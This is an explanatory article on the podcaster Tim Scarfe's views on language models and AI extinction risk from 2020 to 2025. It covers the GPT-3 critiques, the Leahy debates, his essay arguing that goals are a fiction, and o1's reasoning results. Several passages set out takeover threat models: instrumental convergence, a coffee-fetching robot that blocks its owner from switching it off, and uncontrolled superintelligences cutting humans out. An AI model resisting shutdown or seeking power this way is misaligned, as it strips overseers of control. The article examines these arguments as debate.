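# Tim Scarfe of Machine Learning Street Talk: his views on language models and existential risk, 2020 to 2026

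## Scarfe, his programme and his early doubts about language models, 2020 to 2022

Tim Scarfe runs and hosts Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a programme of long technical interviews about artificial intelligence that began in April 2020 and is released as video and podcast. He holds a doctorate, and before MLST he had a YouTube channel called Machine Learning Dojo. His guests include people who build AI systems and people who think those systems are a dead end. Two disputes recur in the interviews. One is whether large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, understand, reason or create. The other is whether advanced AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless.

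Scarfe's position on language models from 2020 to 2022 is less clear than his reputation as a sceptic who later softened would suggest. Most of the written record from those years consists of episode descriptions and chapter headings, which mainly describe the guests' views.

### Three YouTubers and a panel

The first episode, on 24 April 2020, introduced MLST as a joint project of three YouTubers: Scarfe, Connor Shorten of Henry AI Labs, and Yannic Kilcher, known for his videos explaining research papers. Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, was one of four special guests. Shorten is not listed on any panel after June 2020. By mid-2022, the show's description of itself listed Scarfe and Duggar as running it and Kilcher as a regular. The more recent description on its podcast page lists Scarfe as running it and Duggar as appearing regularly.

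In the early shows, two or three hosts mostly talked through a new paper. Interviews gradually became the main format, often preceded by a long recorded introduction by Scarfe. In the July 2021 episode with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the conversation starts almost 27 minutes in. Lex Fridman, in his own podcast's episode with Ishan Misra, called MLST "excellent" and said that hearing Misra there had helped persuade him to invite Misra too.

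### Telling the host's view from the question

A good interviewer says many things he does not believe, because he puts the sceptic's objections to enthusiasts and the enthusiast's objections to sceptics. A question from Scarfe, taken alone, is therefore no evidence of his opinion. His own introductions and postscripts are much better evidence, because he has no guest to provoke, and a text he signed is better still. A claim is also probably his if he volunteers it to guests on opposite sides, or sticks to it after a guest has rejected it.

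It is often unclear who wrote the episode descriptions, since most are unsigned and many use "we". A few identify the writer. The one for a February 2022 interview with the linguist Guy Emerson lists "myself, Dr. Tim Scarfe" among the panel. That makes it likely, though not certain, that Scarfe also wrote the first-person description of the April 2021 interview with François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library. The writer had found Chollet inspiring for years and said his 2019 paper on measuring intelligence had "a huge impact on my thinking". For this period, the description is about the most direct clue to where Scarfe's ideas came from.

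### What the argument was about

Posit's *A Hacker's Guide to Open Source LLMs* (2023) defines a language model as a model that predicts the next word of a sentence or fills in missing words. To write a paragraph, the model predicts a token, which may be a word or only part of one, adds it to the text and predicts again. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, did this using 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Its novelty was that a user could put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt and GPT-3 would often continue in the same way, with no further training.

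The main rival proposal on MLST was neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. The network handles perception and guessing, where rules are hard to write down. The symbolic part handles steps that must be exact, using rules such as "carry the one", which work even on numbers nobody has written out before. Critics of LLMs doubted that a network trained only on text would learn such rules, however much text it got.

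### The case against GPT-3

MLST covered GPT-3 within days of its announcement. In *OpenAI GPT-3* (6 June 2020), Scarfe, Kilcher and Shorten discussed whether the model was reasoning, whether it could do mathematics, and whether such systems were "memorization machines". In September, Scarfe and Duggar returned to these questions without guests in *Explainability, Reasoning, Priors and GPT-3*. They went through critiques by Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who is one of the best-known critics of deep learning, and Walid Saba, a longtime researcher in language understanding.

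Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had just published one of the sharpest attacks on GPT-3. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) gave the model short everyday situations to continue. In one of them, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway, so to get it through "you will have to". GPT-3 continued that you remove the door, using a table saw to cut it in half and taking away the top half. Doors, tables and saws are related, but the plan is useless because the bottom half of the door is still in the way. Anyone who had moved furniture would have tipped the table on its side. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but did not grasp what they refer to.

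Such failures were easy to find. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, includes another. The critic Gary Smith asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and it replied that it was, because "the spiral stairs curve outwards". Today's models get both examples right, but this does not fully answer Marcus's argument, which concerned how models produce their answers as well as how many they get wrong.

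By November the MLST panel had access to GPT-3, and it recorded a special of nearly four hours with Marcus, Saba and Connor Leahy, a founder of the open-source research group EleutherAI, as guests. The podcast version, released on 28 November 2020, was much shorter. According to the chapter list of the video version, Machine Learning Street Talk's *We Got Access To GPT-3!*, the panel asked GPT-3 for sorting code in Python, tested a substitution cipher, treated the model as a database, and tried the line "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase".

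That last prompt is a Winograd schema, a well-known type of test. If the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, "it" is the trophy. With "small" in place of "big", "it" is the suitcase. Only one word differs, so counting which words occur together should not help much, and the test's designers thought a machine would need to know something about containers. Language models beat the test anyway. When Saba came back to MLST in March 2022, the episode's reading list included a paper titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Critics can answer that the test turned out to be too weak, and they may well be right, but a critic who says so each time models pass a test should also say what result they would accept.

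Saba had a deeper objection, and the panel also tried some of his examples on GPT-3. People leave out whatever a listener can supply. "Mary enjoyed a sandwich", for example, means that Mary enjoyed eating it. Saba concluded that the information needed to understand a text is not in the text, so a system that learns only from text can't learn it. The weak point in this argument is that, across billions of pages, somebody does write that people eat sandwiches, and a model might put together from many texts what each one leaves out. Leahy took the optimistic side in the special, and one chapter of that interview is headed "pattern matching is Turing complete", meaning that enough pattern matching can in principle carry out any computation.

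Scarfe gave closing remarks alongside Saba and Kilcher. The headings preserve the prompts and topics but not GPT-3's answers or what Scarfe concluded from them, so the episode documents his questions better than his opinion. Three weeks earlier, Machine Learning Street Talk's *#029 GPT-3, Prompt Engineering, Trading, AI Alignment, Intelligence* (2020) included a chapter titled "GPT-3, we have changed our minds". The title does not indicate which of the four panellists had changed their minds, or in which direction, so it does not establish that Scarfe changed his.

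### Chollet, Marcus and the charge of memorising

Chollet's argument gave these complaints a theoretical basis. In the 2019 paper, which MLST covered in June 2020, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much experience it has had. He argued that skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, because an experimenter with unlimited training data can produce any level of it. An LLM's high exam score could therefore reflect either an ability to handle new problems or the enormous amount of text it was trained on. As a better test, Chollet proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that is meant to require only knowledge close to what humans are born with.

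According to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary of the 16 April 2021 interview, Chollet also said that neural networks suit problems where small changes in the input make small changes in the answer, but not reasoning or planning, where one altered step can change the whole result. Because many real problems involve both, he wanted AI to write small programs from a few examples, with a neural network guiding the search for them. Guests on the following episodes made related arguments. On 4 June 2021 Marcus and the Brazilian computer scientist Luis Lamb made the case for neurosymbolic AI, and on 25 July Mitchell argued that AI keeps falling short of forecasts partly because people understand so little about intelligence.

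It is unclear how far Scarfe himself shared these views, but he picked the guests and, if he wrote the Chollet description, he greatly admired at least one of the critics. The unsigned descriptions lean the same way. The one for April 2022, on work by Yasaman Razeghi at UC Irvine, is openly partisan. Razeghi had found that language models did better on reasoning problems whose terms were more common in the training data. Machine Learning Street Talk's *NLP benchmarks, ML DevOps, interoperability with Yasaman Razeghi and Prof. Sameer Singh* (2022) presents this as proof that LLMs do well on reasoning tasks only "because they memorize the dataset", and criticises OpenAI for not having checked.

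The finding is a good reason not to take benchmark scores at face value, but it does not show what the description claims. Accuracy would rise with frequency if a model were memorising, but also if it had learned a general method imperfectly and applied it more reliably to familiar material.

Scarfe plainly speaks for himself on the subject once, in March 2022, when he spent the first quarter of an hour of an episode on Marcus's new article about deep learning hitting a wall. The episode description says he "dissects" the article, which could mean he defended it or attacked it. Leahy, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Christian Szegedy, a Google researcher who hoped to automate mathematics, all had long interviews, so the guest list was not one-sided. Scarfe appears to have been drawn to the critics and to have given their arguments a great deal of room, and MLST's headline claims in these years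 often seem stronger than the evidence behind them.

### Interpolation, and an argument that needed repair

A common criticism of neural networks was that they only interpolate, meaning that they answer within the range of their examples, as when someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock estimates it for one o'clock. Estimating the temperature at midnight from the same two readings would be extrapolation, because midnight is outside their range. If networks could only interpolate, they would be useless for anything truly new.

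Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, took the charge literally. Treat each training example as a point in space. The convex hull of these points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all or, put algebraically, every weighted average

λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ, with no weight below zero and the weights adding up to 1.

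A new example counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull or on its edge, and as extrapolation if it falls outside. Synced's *Yann LeCun Team Challenges Current Beliefs on Interpolation and Extrapolation* (2021) reported that new examples almost never fall inside the hull when the data has more than about 100 dimensions.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 small colour pictures, 32 pixels by 32, each described by 3,072 numbers that vary independently. A new picture can be inside the hull only if each of its numbers lies between the lowest and highest training values for that number. The chance of this is 999/1001, or 99.8%, for a single number, but only about 0.2% for all 3,072 together. The chance of being inside the hull is even lower, because the hull fills only part of the box defined by those limits.

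On this definition, working networks extrapolate all the time, so the claim that they "only interpolate" is false. LeCun and Randall Balestriero made this argument on MLST on 4 January 2022, and according to the unsigned episode description, the discussion had "completely changed how we think about neural networks". Their argument did not show that networks can cope with really new inputs, since a picture can be outside the hull and still look very much like one the network has seen.

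Scarfe seems to have kept the doubt but expressed it in different words. In February he explained on air the spline theory of neural networks, which Balestriero had helped develop. On this theory, a common type of network divides the space of possible inputs into a huge number of regions and applies one simple linear rule in each. The network can therefore be thought of as a lookup table that finds the region an input falls in and fetches the rule for it. Several episodes that spring have chapter headings comparing networks to hash tables, a kind of lookup table. The comparison is better than the old slogan, though it leaves open how much a table can do if training has built the regions well.

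### Leahy and the question of risk

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. In a 2025 interview on The Great Simplification, Leahy argued bluntly that the risk is real, asking "who would win?" if a more intelligent species wanted our resources.

MLST first gave the subject a full episode on 1 November 2020, when Scarfe, Kilcher and Alex Stenlake interviewed Leahy for two hours. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm*, Leahy thought that AI would go wrong by default and that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, was "philosophy with a deadline". They returned more than once to the stop button problem, which Leahy later explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking using the example of a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible.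 When its owner sees it smashing through the house and reaches for the off switch, the robot gets in the way. It would do this even without a will to live, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

Seven weeks later the programme had a guest with the opposite view, Eray Özkural, an AI researcher from Turkey. He called the warnings of Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky a form of neo-Luddism that diverted research money through fear, and he doubted that AI would improve itself explosively. Scarfe was on the panel for both episodes, but neither episode's description shows whether he found Leahy or Özkural more convincing. The second episode has mocking chapter titles, such as "Fear the Basilisk!", but they match Özkural's views too closely to be evidence of Scarfe's.

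There is therefore little evidence of Scarfe's view of risk before 2023, and much less than of his view of LLMs. He took the subject seriously enough to keep inviting Leahy, who also joined the panel for interviews with the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, Scarfe recorded another long conversation with Leahy, by then chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, for Machine Learning Street Talk's *#112 AVOIDING AGI APOCALYPSE*. Within months, Scarfe was arguing a position on extinction in public debate with Leahy.

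## The extinction debates of 2023 and the argument that goals are a fiction

ChatGPT brought AI extinction, previously a specialist worry, into the newspapers, and in 2023 MLST became one of the places where people argued about it at length. Between May and August, Leahy took part in three debates on the programme, with the open-source investor Joseph Jacks, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach and the hacker and entrepreneur George Hotz. In an undated announcement, MLST said he would also debate Grady Booch of IBM, with Scarfe moderating.

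The safety advocates mostly relied on an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Its first premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, including a trivial or harmful one. Its second premise, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals are served by the same means. A system that makes paperclips and a system that cures diseases would both do better with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch them off. A powerful system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to take control away from people, even if it bore them no malice.

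### Scarfe as host and referee

Scarfe and Duggar interviewed Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, for two hours on the programme on 21 May. The episode's title quotes Miles as saying "There is a good chance this kills everyone". The topic list of Machine Learning Street Talk's *ROBERT MILES* (2023) places the orthogonality thesis just before a discussion of anthropomorphic language, and criticism of the existential-risk and alignment communities later. Scarfe made the same points in writing about six months later, but the list does not show which of them he raised with Miles or how Miles replied.

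The only paper in the episode's references, Rylan Schaeffer's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, supports the sceptics. Part of the fear of AI is that dangerous abilities might appear without warning, because larger models had seemed to acquire some skills all at once. Schaeffer and his co-authors attribute much of this to how the models were scored. Suppose a model does sums with five-digit answers and has an 80% chance of getting each digit right. It gets the whole answer right about 33% of the time. If the chance per digit rises to 95%, that figure jumps to 77%. Someone who scored each digit separately would have seen steady progress. This is a good reason to choose measurements carefully, but it is only mildly reassuring, because what a user can do with the model depends on whether the whole answer is right.

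Bach and Leahy met in June. Bach expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all kinds of thinking, within our lifetimes and "quite possibly very soon", and was delighted by the prospect. He thought global regulation was unrealistic, and doubted that anyone could write down "human values" for a machine to follow, because individuals choose their own. According to the description and quotations in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023), Leahy replied that he too would like to live alongside friendly AGI, but that this would not happen by default. He argued that a species that can't coordinate ends in ruin, and a system with more or less random values takes over. He named his mother, Bach and "Tim" among the people he did not want to die.

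Scarfe opened the August debate with Hotz by introducing the two men in the style of a boxing announcer, and he promised to step in only if things got out of hand. He then let them argue without him for most of an hour and a half, so the event shows how he ran a debate but gives little evidence of what he believed.

Hotz opened by agreeing that intelligence is dangerous. He feared a government or company having superintelligence when he did not, which would leave him like a chicken on a farm. He wanted to spread AI so widely that no single system could dominate. Leahy replied that humanity would not get far enough to have that problem. He said nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, so the likely result was several uncontrolled ones that dealt with each other and cut humans out.

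Leahy and Hotz disagreed less than the debate's billing suggested. Leahy said the chance that GPT-4 by itself could end humanity was zero or nearly zero. Hotz accepted in principle a cap on the computation used to train a model, but objected that Leahy's cap was far too low. Leahy defended it partly as ordinary caution and partly because someone might find a much more efficient algorithm, so that existing computers would be enough. Hotz answered that waiting was not safe either in a world full of nuclear weapons.

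They also disagreed about where a desire for power comes from. Leahy expected that having more options would help a system get most of the things it might want. Hotz traced the human appetite for power to evolution, which did not produce AI. He later granted that some powerful optimisers would seek power but questioned whether they would get it, since he sought power himself and people constantly thwarted him. This is a better objection than the one about evolution, and it shifts the question to how much stronger the system is than its opponents.

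### The verdicts on the Munk Debate

Scarfe gave his own opinions more freely when he and David Foster, who wrote a textbook on generative deep learning, recorded a commentary on the Munk Debate of June 2023. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

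The written summary from Machine Learning Street Talk is unsigned and mostly presents the verdicts as joint, so its wording should not be attributed to Scarfe. According to the summary, both men strongly disagreed with Tegmark, who said that AI had an unparalleled "blast radius" but offered no credible mechanism by which it would lead to extinction. They faulted Bengio for assuming that machines would develop a desire for self-preservation, when current systems showed no evidence of human-like desires. They strongly agreed with Mitchell, who considered talk of malevolent or misguided superintelligence to be speculation. The summary adds that such claims were overblown and harmful to progress.

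LeCun was on the side they favoured, but they criticised him too. They agreed with him about how narrow existing AI was, but found him too general, with no details about what current systems could not do or why nobody should fear superintelligence in the near future. According to the summary, Scarfe himself complained that without such details the discussion descended into "philosophy". Of the four verdicts, this is the most useful for judging Scarfe, because it shows him asking for specifics from his allies as well as his opponents, although the summary does not record him asking Mitchell for any.

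The complaint about Tegmark is fair, because someone who predicts the end of the world should be able to describe at least one way it could happen. But the commentary as a whole seems to address a different motion from the one debated. It concludes that no speaker made a credible case that *today's* AI poses an existential threat, and it lists what is still missing for human-level AI, including a body, emotions and common sense. The motion was about AI research and development and did not specify a date. Leahy would have agreed about today's AI, as he told Hotz a few weeks later, but that did not reassure him at all.

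Foster argued that nobody can conclude from speculation alone that AI is a threat. Engineers can reject a bad bridge design before the bridge is built, but they have a well-tested theory of loads and materials. The extinction argument had no theory of that quality behind it in 2023, which justifies wide uncertainty but not confidence that the risk is negligible. The summary also includes a demand for "extraordinary evidence" before any restriction on research. How much evidence a policy needs depends on the burden it imposes, and requiring a company to test a model is much less burdensome than forbidding it to build one.

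The criticism of Bengio misses because the extinction argument does not require machines to come to fear death. Leahy's coffee-fetching robot resists being switched off even though it has no will to live. The argument does seem to require that the robot have a goal, and Scarfe criticized the idea of goals next.

### *Agentialism and the Free Energy Principle*

That is the title of the essay Scarfe published in MLST's Substack newsletter around the turn of 2024. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, *Machine Learning Street Talk*, lists only one other full essay.

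Scarfe starts with language models, which he thinks have no agency of their own and extend the thinking of the person who uses them. An expert can filter the output, but a beginner may not notice when it is wrong. A model does very little unless somebody prods it, and the interesting results come from how they prod it.

The next step concerns agency in general. Realists about goals think that a system really has them, whether or not anyone is watching, while instrumentalists think that "goal" is a word observers use because it helps them predict behaviour. Scarfe takes the instrumentalist side, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. For example, people naturally say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, and this is useful to anyone playing against it, but nobody would expect to find a want inside the program.

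His best illustration is carcinisation, the evolution of a crab-like shape in several unrelated lines of crustaceans. Similar pressures kept producing similar bodies, so evolution appears to have been pursuing a goal even though no one planned the result. Scarfe suggests that human planning may be less different from this than people like to think, with much of it happening in the wider system of people, tools and shared information. He also cites the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose research found that infants see other people's actions as aimed at goals from very early on. If people are born with this tendency, they will probably see some goals that aren't there.

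In a LinkedIn post introducing the essay, he asked why, if goals are only "an anthropomorphic instrumental fiction", so many researchers expect to reach AGI by modelling them explicitly. He put the same question to people who worry about extinction. Bostrom treats intelligence and goals as separate, so a superintelligence could be given the purpose of making paperclips. Scarfe replies that goals and intelligence both emerge from physical processes and "are likely to be entangled in an extremely complex fashion". If there is no separate goal, he thinks, the orthogonality thesis loses its basis, as does the list of sub-goals that every intelligent system is supposed to share.

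Calling goals a fiction conflicts with saying that they are entangled with intelligence, because goals that emerge from physical dynamics are real in some sense. The argument works better without the word "fiction". A system's goal and its intelligence would then be an observer's two descriptions of the same organisation, and nobody could change the goal without changing the intelligence. This fits how developers make language models, since training shapes a model's abilities and tendencies together. It also makes the paperclip example look artificial. It does not make a good outcome likely, because training could just as well produce a combination of abilities and tendencies that nobody wanted.

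Scarfe also argues that AGI will be hard to build. He believes that natural intelligence depends on complex physical processes that would take an enormous amount of computation to simulate, and that the shortcuts researchers use will not get them to AGI. In a dispute with Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, he called it "preposterous" to think that a language model with a goal-directed search on top would create new knowledge. If he is right, dangerous AI is a long way off. But these are predictions about what machines will be able to do, and they don't depend on whether goals are real.

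### What the free energy principle adds

Much of the essay's theory comes from Karl Friston, a neuroscientist MLST had interviewed several times. Alignment Forum's *Free Energy Principle* describes his principle as the idea that brains and other physical systems are organised to minimise prediction error, the gap between what they predict and what happens. A system can close the gap by changing its prediction or by acting to make it come true. Friston's account of how systems do both is called active inference.

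The mathematics starts with surprise, which is −ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability that the system's model gives to an observation *o*. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has about 4.6. Free energy is then

F = −ln *p*(*o*) + D,

where D measures how far the system's beliefs about the causes of the observation are from the best beliefs it could hold given its model. D is never below zero, so free energy is never less than surprise. A system that keeps F low therefore keeps surprise low as well.

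Friston's principle appeals to an instrumentalist because no term in the equation stands for a goal. In this description a human body "expects" to be at about 37 degrees. Cold makes the body's readings improbable, and shivering or fetching a coat makes them probable again. An observer says that the person wants to be warm, but the expectation already explains the behavior. The theory can also describe a stone, since a stone has a boundary and keeps its shape for a while, but systems that regulate themselves in richer ways count as having more agency. Scarfe extends the idea to things without bodies, such as markets and cultures. The description of *DOES AI HAVE AGENCY?*, a Machine Learning Street Talk episode with Friston, places agency particularly where organisms "appear to plan ahead", and the word "appear" is compatible with Scarfe's argument that goals are a fiction.

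Though a follower of active inference, he noted that practical versions of it tend to put explicit goals and planning back in, and asked what they lose by doing so. When VERSES, the company where Friston works, publicly invited OpenAI to stop competing and help it build AGI, he called the move "at best a cynical PR stunt and at worst AGI grifting".

Others doubt the principle itself. The critical essay *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* objects that the principle is a tautology that no observation could refute and that adds nothing to its assumptions. This is a serious problem for anyone using the principle to identify dangerous machines, because a theory that covers stones, people and markets equally well rules out very little.

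Accepting the principle is no reason to worry less about AI. A machine could "expect" the world to be full of paperclips and act to make it so. It would have no goal, in the sense that the equation contains no term for one, but it would still do everything that Bostrom's paperclip maximiser does.

### When a system behaves as though it had a goal

Scarfe had put the instrumentalist view of goals to Leahy in conversation. Leahy's arguments elsewhere work as a reply even if that view is correct. He told Hotz that most of the things one could want are easier to get with more options, which is a claim about which actions lead to which results. The argument still holds if "wants" is replaced with "reliably brings about, despite obstacles". A system that reliably brings about some result will tend to get around whatever stands in the way, including a person reaching for the off switch. Leahy also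 told Hotz that he himself had no "true global function to maximize" and would just like his friends to be alive in fifty years.

Instrumentalism makes this objection harder to escape. Dennett's reason for describing a chess program as wanting to win is that the description predicts its moves. Anyone who keeps the description for that reason must also accept its unwelcome predictions. The AI safety organisation LawZero takes the same practical approach in *Goals Without Authors*, where "implicit agency" means a model's tendency to act as though it had goals of its own.

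Scarfe's best reply would be that a useful fiction may not give reliable predictions beyond the cases people have tried it on. A person could predict a moth's path across a room quite well by assuming that it aims at the flame, but it would be rash to conclude that the moth will make long-term plans to obtain flames. The extinction argument makes a similar leap, from behaviour in familiar situations to behaviour in a situation no machine has ever been in, where it could overpower everyone. A realist can justify the leap by saying that the goal exists inside the system and will keep guiding it, but an instrumentalist can't, because they treat the goal only as a way of predicting behaviour. This reply would weaken the prediction that the machine would plan its way to power. It wouldn't show that the system is safe, since a machine can do great damage in an unfamiliar situation without any strategy.

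How much the argument that goals are a fiction weakens the extinction argument depends on what people train machines to do. In a LessWrong discussion headed *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the extinction argument, points out that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. A system that finishes long projects therefore has to keep finding new approaches as things go wrong. The moth is a poor comparison because it can't do this. Another participant replies that a system can achieve long-run goals even though the components doing the work do not "want" them, and gives corporations and language-model agents as examples.

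The corporation is a good example for both sides. It has no mind, yet it can keep polluting a river even if every employee would prefer that it stopped, so the lack of an inner want doesn't protect the river. But a corporation works through people who can refuse an order or call a newspaper. If an AI system consists of parts that don't share its apparent goal, its operators may be able to inspect those parts and use some of them to check the others. Whether the goal is real, or where it is located, would then matter a great deal for how to make the system safe, but much less for whether to worry about it.

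Scarfe can also appeal to his claim that agency depends on an agent's surroundings, which implies that a clever program alone in a data centre is less formidable than it sounds. Leahy had already accepted most of the premise when he told Bach that much of what people call intelligence is outside the brain, in tools, culture and social networks. He was still worried, which is understandable because a program with an internet connection can use many of the same tools and read most of the same culture.

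The essay's opening claim, that language models have no agency of their own, is Scarfe's strongest, because it is about particular machines and people can check it. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, who takes active inference seriously, made the related point on AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) that the language models of the time lacked the fast feedback loop between action and perception that living things have. A chatbot usually got no information about what happened after it answered. Developers could change that by letting a model run commands and read the results. Some had been trying since the spring of 2023 with programs such as AutoGPT, which fed a model's output back to it so that it could choose its own next step.

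## Reasoning models and renewed arguments about risk, 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to build on its own output, much as AutoGPT did, but within a single answer. It writes a long chain of intermediate steps, most of which the user never sees, before replying. People soon called such systems "reasoning models", although it was disputed whether they reason. Scarfe and Duggar argued about that question within a week of the release.

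### Training a model to show its working

A language model that must multiply two four-digit numbers at once has to do all the work while producing a handful of digits. Writing down the partial products first lets it read them back and add them up. Users had already been getting better answers by asking models to think step by step.

OpenAI trained o1 to do this. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the company generated large numbers of these chains and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. OpenAI disclosed few details, but ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on Chollet's puzzles, guessed that the rewards came from automatic checks in mathematics and programming and from human judgments elsewhere.

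Each of Chollet's puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that loose blocks fall to the bottom, or that the largest shape takes the colour of the smallest. People find the puzzles easy. Two who tried the competition's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

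On a set of puzzles that ARC Prize keeps unpublished, o1-preview scored 18%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, and 14% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the 400 public puzzles it tied with Claude but took 70 hours, compared with 30 minutes for Claude. ARC Prize concluded that OpenAI had moved from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning", and that AI still needed new ideas.

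Three months later a preview of o1's successor, o3, scored 75.7% on the unpublished set, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. The extra computation halved the failures but raised the cost per puzzle from about $27 to $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports these figures and discloses that OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. This was legitimate, because the practice puzzles exist for learning the format. But ARC Prize had not tested an o3 without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

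The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reported that it scored 41% or 53% on the same unpublished set, depending on the setting. Both scores are far above GPT-4o's 5%.

Chollet saw the December result as a real break with the past. In his account, an ordinary LLM stores millions of small programs absorbed from human writing and retrieves whichever one fits the prompt. This works well until a problem needs a program that it hasn't stored. He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of steps to assemble a new program for each puzzle. He cautioned that a chain of steps in English can't be run like code to see whether it works, so another model presumably has to evaluate it and may be wrong about unfamiliar problems. He also didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find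 very easy.

This was a large concession from Chollet, whose ideas had supplied much of the theory behind MLST's criticism of LLMs. The concession was his, not Scarfe's, and it came three months after Scarfe and Duggar had given their verdict on o1.

### Whether o1 reasons

Scarfe and Duggar recorded a long discussion of o1-preview and cut about an hour from it before release. According to the show's notes, they discussed the limits of neural networks as computers, the meaning of "reasoning" and using LLMs as tools for thinking, and both stressed that people need to oversee what the models produce. The notes don't separate Scarfe's criticisms from Duggar's, but other evidence helps to distinguish them.

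The argument about computers was mainly Duggar's. He held that the difference between Turing machines and finite automata explains some of the limitations of current LLMs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, while a finite automaton has only a fixed number of internal states. If a finite automaton has to check that every opening bracket in a text has a closing one, it will fail on a long enough run of opening brackets because it runs out of states to count them with.

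This argument is mathematically sound, but the limit is extremely remote. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 128,000 of them at a time can receive about 10^640,000 different texts. Brains also have finite memory. The practical limits are more worrying. A model may lose its place in a long procedure well before it runs out of room, or may never have learned to use its working space properly. Experiments can detect those failures, and better training might fix them.

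Duggar also brought a puzzle about a pillar with four holes and a switch in each. It closely resembles a puzzle about four glasses on a turntable, which Martin Gardner popularised in the 1970s. In the switch form, the player tries to make four hidden switches point the same way. On each turn the player reaches into two holes, feels the switches and sets each one either way. The pillar then spins, so the player no longer knows which hole is which. A bell rings when all four switches agree. Nutshell's *Exploring the Intricacies of Neural Networks and Reasoning in AI*, an automatic summary of what appears to be this discussion, mentions a procedure guaranteed to succeed within six steps and describes the hosts finding errors in the model's solution.

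The following procedure always works:

1. Choose two opposite holes and set both switches up.
2. Choose two neighbouring holes and set both up. If the bell stays silent, exactly one switch is still down.
3. Choose two opposite holes. If one switch is down, turn it up and the bell rings. If both are up, turn one down, which leaves two neighbouring switches down.
4. Choose two neighbouring holes and flip both switches. Either the bell rings, or the switches now alternate around the pillar.
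5. Choose two opposite holes and flip both. The bell rings.

The puzzle is a good test because the player has to keep track of every arrangement that the bell's silence has not ruled out. Failing it is weaker evidence of memorising, because Gardner's version is well known and a model that only stored and retrieved text had a decent chance of having encountered the answer, perhaps in a different form. The failure fits better with a model that had learned to reason, but unreliably.

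Other testers had a very different impression. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reports that o1-preview solved every text puzzle its writer had used on earlier models, including one that required seeing that 20 pairs of six-sided dice can't add up to 250. He found it surprisingly hard to invent puzzles the model couldn't solve. These successes are compatible with one failure on a pillar puzzle, but together the results make a flat "no" hard to defend.

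Scarfe's own criticism seems to be that a model's competence is like Swiss cheese. A model may solve one problem and then fail a closely related one because its training covered the first but not the second. The comparison came up in the o1 discussion, and the MLST host used it again in an interview two months later. It succeeds the old complaint that networks only interpolate, and is better because people can test it by changing the details of a problem and checking whether the answers are still correct.

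### Shapira's reply and Duggar's P(doom)

Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a podcast on AI extinction, and belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, published a reply of more than two hours on 18 September. He introduced the MLST discussion as an interesting video "FOR ME TO DISAGREE WITH". According to the episode's chapter list, he discussed Turing machines, the training of o1, the argument against LLMs' reasoning and the Swiss cheese comparison, which took up almost 15 minutes. A week later he returned to the question of whether LLMs are finite automata or Turing machines.

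Duggar then went on Shapira's podcast, in an episode released on 8 October. They spent a little under an hour on computation and LLMs. One chapter is about whether the mathematician Terence Tao is a Turing machine. This raises a difficulty for Duggar, because if a fixed memory rules out reasoning, it rules out Tao's reasoning too. Another chapter compares people and LLMs at factoring numbers. Shapira apparently conceded a point in the part about Turing machines, where one chapter is titled "Liron Concedes on a Point!".

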